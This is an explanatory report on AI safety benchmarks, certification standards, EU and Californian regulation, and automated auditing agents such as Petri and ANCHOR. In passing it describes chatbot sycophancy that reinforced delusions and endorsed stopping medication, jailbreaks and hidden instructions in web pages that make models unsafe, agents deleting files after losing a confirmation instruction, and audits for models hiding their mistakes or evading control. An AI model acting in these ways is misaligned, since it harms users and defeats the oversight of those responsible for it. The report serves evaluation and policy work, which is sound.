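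The test format explains some of the omissions. MLCommons excludes bias because detecting it can require a longer context or repeated interactions. The same limit prevents the benchmark from testing for delusions that build up over weeks of conversation. Sycophancy isn't one of the twelve hazards either, although GPT-4o's approval of a user's decision to stop taking medication might have counted as bad specialised advice.

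The benchmark's definition of specialised advice covers medical, legal, financial and electoral advice that comes without a disclaimer. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), the test checks whether a chatbot gives such advice without recommending a qualified expert. A developer could therefore improve the score by training a model to add that recommendation, even if the advice remained poor. The benchmark also doesn't test whether answers are useful, so a chatbot that refused every request could earn an Excellent grade.

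A model can also do well on a listed hazard in ordinary use but do worse when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several of the most advanced models received Good or Very Good grades in standard use, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round their safeguards. MLCommons is developing a separate jailbreak benchmark to measure this drop. It publishes the draft results without naming the models, so buyers cannot yet use them to compare products.

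The first version of the benchmark had an even larger gap between its list and its tests. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* named 13 categories of hazard but had tests for only seven, and it warned readers not to use the benchmark to assess safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) identified a shortage of safety benchmarks for other languages and for images. MLCommons now offers tests in French and Chinese, and its jailbreak benchmark includes images. The whole family of benchmarks still has only 477 test images, compared with 59,624 text prompts.

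General benchmarks can also miss harms to particular groups of users. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard, a model that filters dangerous requests to chatbots, on 65 unsafe prompts that a pupil might type and 65 safe ones, all generated from reports of real incidents. The filters caught only 48 to 51 per cent of the unsafe prompts. But 37 of the unsafe prompts concerned cheating at school, which many people would not consider a safety hazard. The filters had also been trained on a different list of hazards, so the result is better evidence that the lists differ than that the filters work badly.

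### Two certificates, two kinds of promise

AILuminate grades how a model answers prompts, while ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit its own work, and correct what goes wrong. It must also compare its controls with those listed in an annex and justify leaving any of them out. An independent auditor then checks whether the organisation has such a process and follows it.

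The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers, so two companies could both hold the certificate while their chatbots earned opposite grades on AILuminate. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, the standard requires a company to search for risks. But the company decides where to look, much as a toymaker does when it writes its own risk analysis under EU law. An auditor can more easily check that the company followed its procedure than whether that procedure would have found an unfamiliar hazard.

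Companies can combine a process standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 with product tests. MLCommons notes that the testing framework of its partner AI Verify, a foundation owned by Singapore's media and technology regulator, aligns with that standard. A buyer cannot learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone which tests a company chose or how its product performed.

AIUC-1 is closer to a product standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that links certification to insurance, introduced it in 2025 for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Its controls cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Certification combines a review of the maker's safeguards with technical tests of the agent. A certificate therefore means that the agent and its maker met the listed controls, some of which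 concern the agent's behavior.

ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, though an organisation can update its own risk assessment much sooner. AIUC-1's publisher revises its list every quarter and expects certified companies to repeat technical tests during the year. A hazard that becomes known in March could, in principle, be on the list by summer, whereas PFOA took 15 years to go from the EPA's candidate list to a legal limit. But quick revision helps only after someone has noticed the hazard, and a certificate issued before a revision still covers the older list. Insurers could help identify hazards sooner because they see the claims that failures produce, but they would help less with harms that victims cannot trace to an agent.

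### Sorting 210 benchmarks

AILuminate could be unusual in testing only hazards it names. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) makes a wider comparison by reviewing 210 benchmarks. It asks whether AI safety testers were aware of the risk each benchmark addressed, and whether anyone understood that risk well enough to have documented how it occurs. The answers give four categories.

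| Risk the benchmark addresses | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | 170 | 81% | Toxic answers to fixed prompts |
| Expected but poorly understood | 33 | 16% | New kinds of jailbreak |
| Documented, but overlooked in safety testing | 5 | 2% | Errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen | 2 | 1% | Harmful behaviour that appears when several models interact |

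The reviewers searched major conferences and a preprint library for papers containing "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy", then removed irrelevant papers by hand. They found no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and continued to 210 to confirm this. This is a reasonable way to find the main types of benchmark, but it does not make the sample representative. If the search favoured conventional benchmarks, the true share in the first category would be lower than 81 per cent.

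Sorting the benchmarks also required judgement. Two authors first classified ten of them separately and discussed where they differed. The team then divided the benchmarks among all the authors, and a second author checked each classification. Their description of the process doesn't include how often the authors agreed. Yu and colleagues advise readers to treat the exact counts as "indicative trends".

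Two of the reviewers' examples show that a benchmark's category can depend on who classifies it. Programs that automatically search for new jailbreaks fall into the second category because nobody knows in advance which wording will work. But they often look for new ways to produce a listed harm, such as instructions for a crime, so counting all 33 benchmarks in that category as searches for unlisted harms would overstate the number of such searches. In the second example, a study used a language model to write tests and found sycophancy, which the reviewers counted as unforeseen. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy in 2025, so a new benchmark for it would belong in the first category.

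The definition of a benchmark also explains part of the imbalance. A benchmark has fixed tasks and scoring, so its designers must decide beforehand what to look for, and few benchmarks are likely to address harms that nobody had foreseen. The figure of 81 per cent is still useful, because a developer who runs dozens of benchmarks may be repeating tests of similar hazards.

The review also found that benchmarks test those categories narrowly. In 143 benchmarks, or 68 per cent, the tester sends isolated prompts without following up. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A benchmark can therefore list a hazard but test few of the situations in which it hurts people.

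### A failure rate is not a rate of harm

Even on a listed hazard, a score says little about how often users meet harmful answers. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the relevant requests are:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The paper applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, using refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and request rates from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The table uses the paper's full figures. The paper's shorter summary table swaps some of the numbers for violence and sexual content.

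| Category | Refusal rate on the benchmark | Share of real requests | Estimated harmful answers per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. The estimates are rough because benchmark prompts may be harder than ordinary requests and WildChat's users may not be typical. They also don't measure severity, and one answer that helps someone plan an attack could do more harm than a thousand sexual ones.

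A model's potential harm also depends on how many people use it. In a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, the same researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies to 12.5 per cent of messages about suicide attempts. But they estimated a potential burden of harm about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, largely because many more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The estimate measures exposure to poor replies, not injuries, and relies on an assumption about how often teenagers ask for advice. An AI judge scored the replies and agreed exactly with an expert on 77 per cent of a sample of 30.

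### Empty categories and conflicting rankings

Counting benchmarks can exaggerate coverage if many of them contain the same kind of question. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) therefore counted individual questions. They used an AI model to match nearly 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks to the abilities and tendencies that developers of powerful models should consider under the EU's Code of Practice. They found that more than half of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI without human help.

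Other evaluations may still test for the abilities in those empty categories. The study covered popular public benchmarks, most of which measure knowledge and reasoning, but developers and government institutes also run private or specialised evaluations. The classification also depends on the AI judge, and another judge could assign borderline questions differently. Still, a regulator who relied only on the popular benchmarks would have no information on those three abilities.

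Benchmarks for agents fill some of the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 of them, only two of which date from 2023. It sorts the risks into ten categories, including loss of human control, and finds broad coverage. But the benchmarks focus more on outside threats, such as malicious instructions hidden on a web page, than on failures that begin within the agent.

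An agent working on a long task can lose a safety instruction even if no one attacks it. To save space, its software summarises earlier parts of the task, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent may then delete files without asking. A test that only feeds the agent hostile web pages would not reveal this failure.

Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks, which covered harmful requests, hidden instructions and pursuing a goal in ways that break its implied limits. They compared the resulting safety rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. *W* was 0.10 (*p* = 0.94), so the rankings agreed no better than unrelated ones might by chance.

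The test compared only four benchmarks, so it could have missed some agreement between their rankings. The result also doesn't show that any of the four is bad. A model may refuse criminal requests but obey instructions hidden in an email, so accurate benchmarks for those two hazards would rank it differently. But a developer can choose the benchmark on which its model looks best, so a customer who sees a high ranking needs to know which hazard it concerns.

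### Judging the benchmark and the claim separately

A benchmark designer can fairly object to much of this criticism. A useful measurement starts with a narrow definition, and a test of hate speech can leave out computer hacking without being defective. Adding every possible harm would make the results harder to repeat and interpret, and could lead designers to include hazards they do not yet know how to measure, just to make the list look complete.

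Yu and colleagues reply that safety benchmarks should try to capture unknown risks, because undiscovered failures can injure people. They concede that no one can list all the unknowns, and they recommend open-ended exploration. This is a good argument for funding such exploration, but a weak reason to criticise a particular benchmark for having a defined subject.

It is fairer to judge a benchmark by how accurately it measures its stated hazards, and to judge claims based on its score separately. AILuminate can support the claim that a model violated the standard in fewer than half as many answers as the reference. A developer or seller who claims that the model is safe for schools should have to supply evidence about children, long conversations and the way schools would use it.

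Benchmark designers still bear some responsibility. They choose the names of their tests and grades, and they know that people use them to compare products. Peter Mattson of MLCommons told AIwire that AILuminate aims to give "actionable grades" that a non-expert can understand. Simple grades are useful to buyers, but they are also easy to repeat without their limits. The ISO/IEC drafting guide recommended "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because of a similar concern.

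Benchmark designers also influence what developers work on. If buyers require a grade of Very Good from AILuminate, a developer with limited staff may move people from work on bias, which the grade leaves out, to work on the twelve listed hazards. American nursing homes seem to have made similar choices when a website published only some measures of care. The more buyers rely on a benchmark, the stronger the case for its designers to review what it omits.

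### Publishing known blind spots with the score

Yu and colleagues recommend that every safety benchmark state which types of risk it covers, which it excludes, and what it assumes about how people will use the system. A jailbreak benchmark, for example, could say that it does not test manipulation over several messages. They count 72 benchmarks, 34 per cent of the total, that "specify the risks they uncover". Their examples suggest that this ambiguous phrase refers to risks the benchmark does not cover.

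A general warning is not enough. The reviewers found that 198 of the 210 benchmarks acknowledge uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, which readers can easily skip and which applies equally to every product. A specific statement gives a buyer something to do. For AILuminate it might read:

- Tested: twelve hazards, with one artificial prompt and one answer at a time.
- Not tested: bias, long conversations, and actions that the system takes as an agent.
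- Not measured: whether the answers are useful.
- Before using the system with children or as an agent: look for separate tests.

MLCommons already publishes most of this information, but a buyer may see only the grade in an advertisement. Its rules for announcing official results let a developer link to the published results or state the overall grade. More buyers would learn about the blind spots if every such announcement had to include them.

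A careful designer who lists ten omissions in such a statement may look worse than a careless one who lists none, and developers may prefer the benchmark with the shorter list. A common template, in which every designer answers the same questions about populations, languages and types of use, would reduce this disadvantage. Buyers could then compare the answers, and researchers could see which hazards most benchmarks leave out.

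A statement of blind spots can include only those its writers know about. It would have helped with bias in AILuminate or sycophancy at OpenAI, but not with a hazard as little known as GenX once was.

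## AI laws that list risks and may require a search beyond the list

A law can go further than a benchmark's statement of known gaps by requiring companies to look for others. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on lists of banned and high-risk uses. A code of practice attached to the Act also asks developers of the most capable models to look for risks the code does not name. In December 2026 the Act's list of bans grew for the first time, to cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

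### The Act's lists and how they change

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and the original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) describes them. The banned practices include scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, detecting emotions in workplaces and schools, and using deceptive or subliminal techniques to manipulate people. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

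Annex III of the Act lists "high-risk" uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. The maker of a system for one of these uses, such as software that sorts job applications, must manage its risks and meet other requirements before selling it. The annex determines which makers must look for risks, but it doesn't name everything that could go wrong with recruitment software.

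The procedure for adding an entry depends on the list.

| Addition | Who decides | Condition or timing |
|---|---|---|
| A banned practice | Parliament and Council, by passing a law | The Commission looks for serious abuses that EU law does not adequately cover |
| A high-risk use within one of the eight areas | The Commission, under powers the Act gives it | The risk must at least equal that of uses already listed |
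| A new high-risk area | Parliament and Council, by passing a law | The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that |

*Article 112* of the Act also requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the bans or the list of high-risk uses.

### The first yearly review

The European Commission published its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, on 20 May 2026. Officials consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, campaigners and others, and analysed 3,791 AI incidents dating from January 2024 to May 2025. The incidents came from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

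Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 30 per cent needed closer study. Roughly two-thirds of those, or some 760 incidents, involved practices that Article 5 bans or that might deserve a ban. The database draws mainly on media reports, and its summaries were often too brief to show which rule applied. The database would also omit an injury that nobody had connected with AI.

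Most of the member states that took part saw no need to change either list. They argued it was too early, because authorities had not begun to enforce the bans and the rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. That is a sensible reason to wait before rewriting an existing ban, but a weaker reason to wait before adding one. Enforcing the ban on emotion detection at work, for example, will show authorities how well it works but teach them little about practices that are not banned.

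One member state and several other respondents brought up therapy chatbots and AI companions. If a maker markets a chatbot as a treatment for a mental illness, EU medical device rules probably apply. A chatbot that manipulates users or exploits their vulnerability may break one of the existing bans. But the European Commission found that most other self-help chatbots did not match any listed high-risk use. It decided to monitor them and gather evidence, and suggested that telling users they are dealing with an AI might reduce some of the risk. Such a notice would have done little for Allan Brooks, who knew throughout his three weeks of delusion that he was talking to ChatGPT.

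The Commission also chose to monitor AI used for scams, political disinformation, debt collection and the detection of migrants' emotions. But it found one probable gap in the bans, for systems that generate sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. Article 5 banned some manipulative and exploitative systems, but it did not cover these image generators because they did not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

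### How intimate images reached the list

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that the images included one of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images, including some of minors, but does not say who counted them.

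The Commission had already proposed a bill in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, to simplify the AI Act and delay some of its duties. Members of the European Parliament used the bill to pursue a ban. One of them, Sergey Lagodinsky, told Entrevue that he wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding the platforms.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around New Year 2026 | Grok's images cause a public scandal |
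| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal that includes the ban |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission's yearly review reports the gap |
| 8 July 2026 | The presidents of Parliament and Council sign the amendment |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment comes into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban applies |

The ban took about four months from the scandal to a political deal and another seven to apply, compared with 15 years for PFOA in drinking water. But the incidents that led the Commission to flag these images all happened before June 2025, at least half a year before the Grok scandal. The review reported the gap 13 days after legislators had agreed to close it. Public anger seems to have done more than the yearly review to get the harm onto the list, and a harm that causes no outrage could take much longer to be added.

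### What the ban adds to older laws

Much of the conduct was already illegal. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), refers to existing directives on child sexual abuse and on violence against women, and to national remedies that protect a person's image, privacy and dignity. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks from their services. But these laws mostly deal with the person who makes or shares an image, or with the platform that spreads it. The amendment also makes the developer of the image generator responsible.

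A provider may not sell or launch an AI system in the EU if its purpose is to generate such images. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if three conditions hold:

- Someone could foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images with it.
- They could do so without significant technical changes to the system.
- The provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse.

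A person or organisation that uses an AI system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the images. For adults, the ban applies to realistic images, videos and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. It leaves out cartoons and partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so it would apparently not cover the bikini picture of Busch, even though conduct of that kind helped lead people to demand the ban.

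Under the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. The amendment sets no maximum failure rate, so an inspector who gets one forbidden image from a thousand attempts cannot tell from the Act alone whether the system passes. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

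Testing is especially difficult for sexual images of children, because generating them is normally a crime. The amendment makes an exception where national law gives a person a defence for producing the material, such as legitimate testing of whether a system complies with the ban. A developer in a country without a clear defence of this kind might find it hard to check its own product.

### The first days of enforcement, and the critics

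On the day the ban began to apply, nine of the ten most popular "undressing" websites in the EU were still accessible, according to research by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators for the Act, and 11 other countries had made temporary appointments. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the ban began to apply, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. That older law may reach apps run from outside the EU more quickly than the Act.

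The Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who argued that removing an image after the harm is done, or labelling it as artificial, is not enough. This is a strong argument for regulating the tool that makes the image, since a victim cannot make everyone who has copied it delete it.

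In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine campaign groups agree that the harm is severe but object that legislators rushed the ban through a bill meant for technical changes. They wanted the Commission to use the yearly review instead, with proper consultation. They also fear that a vague ban will lead companies to filter out lawful material, such as consensual adult content or information on sexual health, and to worry about liability whenever someone misuses a general-purpose system.

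The final text addresses part of the second objection, since a provider is not liable merely because its system can produce the images. The objection about procedure is harder to judge. The yearly review alone cannot change Article 5, so the groups' preferred route would have required another bill and probably delayed the ban. But a wider consultation might have produced clearer limits, and it would have allowed other unlisted harms to be considered at the same time. EDRi points out that police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and that EU companies may export systems they cannot legally sell at home. It describes these omissions as a "selective recognition of harms", which favours those that attract political and media attention.

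The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. A use can therefore be on that list for more than three years before makers of AI systems for that use have to meet the requirements.

### A code with a list and a search

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, and the strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* is voluntary. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, although companies that sign it may rely on it to show that they comply.

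Every signatory must assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

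The signatory must also search for other risks. It first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images. The signatory must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

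Once a signatory has identified a systemic risk by either method, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has reduced the risk. The rules are slightly stricter for the four specified risks, because the signatory must define measurable capability tiers for each. For other risks, it may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable.

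The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. This testing comes after the company has identified a risk, and its purpose is to understand that risk. If a tester studying cyber offence found something unrelated, the company would have to consider it in its next search for risks. But the Code does not clearly require open-ended testing that starts with no particular risk in mind.

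### What "systemic" leaves out

A signatory can search for risks in almost any subject, but the Code's definition of systemic risk excludes many of the results. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market, and that effect must be able to spread at scale. A danger that ordinary models create just as well is therefore not a systemic risk, even if it hurts many people.

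The table compares how the Act and the Code treat four harms.

| Harm | The Act's bans and high-risk uses | The Code's four specified risks | The Code's wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design | Not listed | Listed | Not needed |
| Sexual images of a real adult without consent | Banned since December 2026 | Not listed | Named as an example, but may fail the definition |
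| Delusions that a chatbot reinforces | Covered only in some cases | Not listed | Public mental health is an example, but the harm may fail the definition |
| Political disinformation | Not clearly listed | Covered if a model enables large-scale manipulation | Democratic processes are an example, but the harm may fail the definition |

The Code names intimate images as an example of what to consider, but people have been making fake ones since about 2017 with much weaker technology. A company could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the most capable models and leave it out. Sycophancy raises a similar question, because a small model can flatter people too. But a more capable model may flatter more persuasively and keep a long conversation coherent, which would make at least part of the risk specific to capability. The Code tells signatories to resolve doubts in good faith,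 considering how likely and how severe the harm is, but two companies that do this could still reach different answers.

There is a good reason for a narrow definition. The independent experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to have these duties and designed demanding procedures for them. In a statement published with the Code, they warn that the Act's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They want the Commission to apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Other laws can deal with more ordinary harms, as the new ban on intimate images does. But a harm that falls outside the Code's definition may also be missing from the Act's lists, which leave out most self-help chatbots.

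### Whether the public can see the search

Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report that describes how it searched for other risks and what it found. It has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results at a high level, but the Code does not require it to include the risks the signatory considered and rejected.

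A company that searched carefully and rejected 20 possible risks for good reasons could therefore publish much the same summary as one that barely searched, with both discussing only the four specified risks. To tell them apart, readers would need the list of rejected risks, with reasons. The AI Office can ask for more detail, so it can judge better, provided it has enough staff to read the reports closely.

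### What happens after a serious incident

The Code's rules on serious incidents cover more than its list of specified risks, because they depend on what happened to people or property. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a serious incident must send a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, by set deadlines.

| Result of the incident | Deadline for first report |
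|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines also apply when the company has only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. It must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The investigation should look for the root cause, including what the model produced and which safeguards failed.

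Signatories must consider an incident when they next compile their lists of possible risks, and the incident can also lead them to broaden their tests. If it seriously undermines a company's reasons for calling a model safe, the company must update its report to the AI Office. Incidents involving a competitor's similar model can count too. In principle, a death linked to one company's chatbot could lead several others to assess a risk that none of them had tested for.

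This depends on someone connecting the injury to the model. The Code tells companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems. Those sources are less likely to reveal a slow harm that users do not complain about.

### California's definition and the freedom of outside testers

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses a narrower definition. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things in that incident:

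- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Both parts of the definition exclude harms that the Code could at least consider. A chatbot that worsened the mental illness of 10,000 people would not meet the definition, because each person would be a separate incident and the chatbot would have done none of the three things. SB 53 also requires incident reports only for catastrophic risk and a few related events, such as a model theft that leads to injury, while the Code's rule on deaths and serious harm to health has no such limit.

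SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not require an independent audit. The developer can limit the outside parties' work to catastrophic risk. An assessor who noticed a different harm might need the developer's permission to publish it, depending on the contract.

The Code gives outside testers more protection. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Signatories can usually delay publication by at most 30 business days. The access is meant for studying an identified systemic risk, but the protection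 covers "publication of findings" without requiring them to concern that risk. An evaluator hired to study cyberattacks could apparently also report that the model encourages delusions.

### A bounded duty or a ceiling

Developers have reason to want a definite list, because an authority could call an open-ended search inadequate after any accident. A list also directs limited expertise towards the largest dangers. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and having them spend their time on minor risks might do society more harm than leaving some of those risks untested.

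The argument against a list is that companies will do only what it requires. The Code gives signatories a reason not to look for more risks, because one that identifies a fifth systemic risk must write scenarios for it, test for it, estimate it and justify to the AI Office why it is acceptable. Developers' own frameworks may still go further than the Code, since a company that wants to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity has other reasons to look.

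A definite list can be combined with a wider search if someone checks the search. The Code lets the AI Office alert signatories to a risk without amending the text, and they must then take that information into account. The Office could have done this with sycophancy or therapy chatbots as soon as it had evidence, without waiting for legislation. But it has to notice the risk itself, and the experts who led the drafting doubted that it could. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff and creating a separate team to follow developments in the most advanced models, which they said nobody was then assigned to do.

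## Methods for finding AI harms that no list names

Developers who follow the EU's Code must search for risks it does not name, but they largely decide how. Researchers call a search for harmful behaviour an open-ended evaluation when it does not start from a fixed list of categories. In the review of 210 safety benchmarks, only two addressed unforeseen risks.

### What developers have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies did so. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

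One group of criteria covers open-ended testing for unknown risks. For full marks, a framework must commit the company to a dedicated process for finding such risks before a model's release and describe the testers' expertise, time, resources and access to the model. An internal process counts for 70 per cent of the score and one run by outsiders for 30 per cent.

| Company | Identifying unknown risks | Whole framework |
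|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 18% |
| G42 | 7% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 33% |
| Meta | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 8% |

On this scale, 10 per cent means a framework barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks. NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". A company that copied the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, but only 10 per cent on unknown risks.

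Stelling and colleagues gave unknown risks little weight. These make up 20 per cent of the risk identification score, which is itself a quarter of the total, so a company could ignore them and still score 95 per cent.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because a research paper does not commit a company to continue a practice. The assessment first appeared in December 2025 and was partly out of date within months. Its 2026 revision still scores Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. These problems do not explain the nine zeros, because a company with a well-funded team looking for unknown risks would have had an obvious place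 to mention it.

### Using one AI model to audit another

A person can hold only a limited number of test conversations with a chatbot in a day. Auditing agents automate this work by having one AI model, the auditor, test another, the target. The best-known is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025.

Each audit begins with a seed instruction, a short text that tells the auditor what type of audit to run. The seed might be an instruction to test whether the target would hide a mistake from its employer. The auditor could then invent an accounting firm, play the target's manager, and ask for a report on accounts that contain an error the target made earlier. No ledger exists, so if the target tries to open one, the auditor makes up its contents. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A person or another AI model then reads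 the transcript for signs of problematic behavior.

An audit's findings depend heavily on the tool used. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with a rival tool, also called ANCHOR, that audits coding agents such as Claude Code and Gemini-CLI. These agents carry out real actions on a computer, whereas Petri only simulates actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a "harm and risk" score of 13.0 with Petri and 82.1 with ANCHOR. Across all the models compared, Petri's scores ranged from 13 to 56, and the models refused 20 to 79 per cent of the time. ANCHOR's scores ranged from 72.3 to 82.8, with no refusals.

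The researchers then gave Petri a stronger auditor model and ANCHOR's own tasks and role-play instructions. Petri's best score for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 12.9, no higher than before. They attribute the remaining gap to the extra training of ANCHOR's auditor and the software around it.

ANCHOR's developers ran this comparison themselves and stood to benefit from a large gap. An auditor that never meets a refusal may also be unusually good at talking a model into harm, which would make its results a better guide to deliberate misuse than to ordinary work. But a developer who had used only Petri would have thought Claude Haiku 4.5 much safer than ANCHOR's results suggest.

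Even a good auditor can miss a rare failure by chance. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations of some kind, the probability that *n* independent audits all miss the failure is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 37 per cent for 100 audits and 5 per cent for 300. With 95 per cent confidence, *n* audits without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean audits, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a service that handled a million such situations daily. The calculation assumes that the situations invented for the audits resemble real ones.

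### Sorting real conversations and incident reports

A developer can study what its users actually do instead of inventing situations. An AI model first summarises each conversation in a sentence or two. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups the similar ones. Analysts read descriptions of the groups and look for ones they did not expect. For example, some users believe, as Allan Brooks did, that a chatbot has helped them make a world-changing discovery. If there were enough such conversations, the program might put them in their own group, and analysts could notice the problem without having thought of it beforehand.

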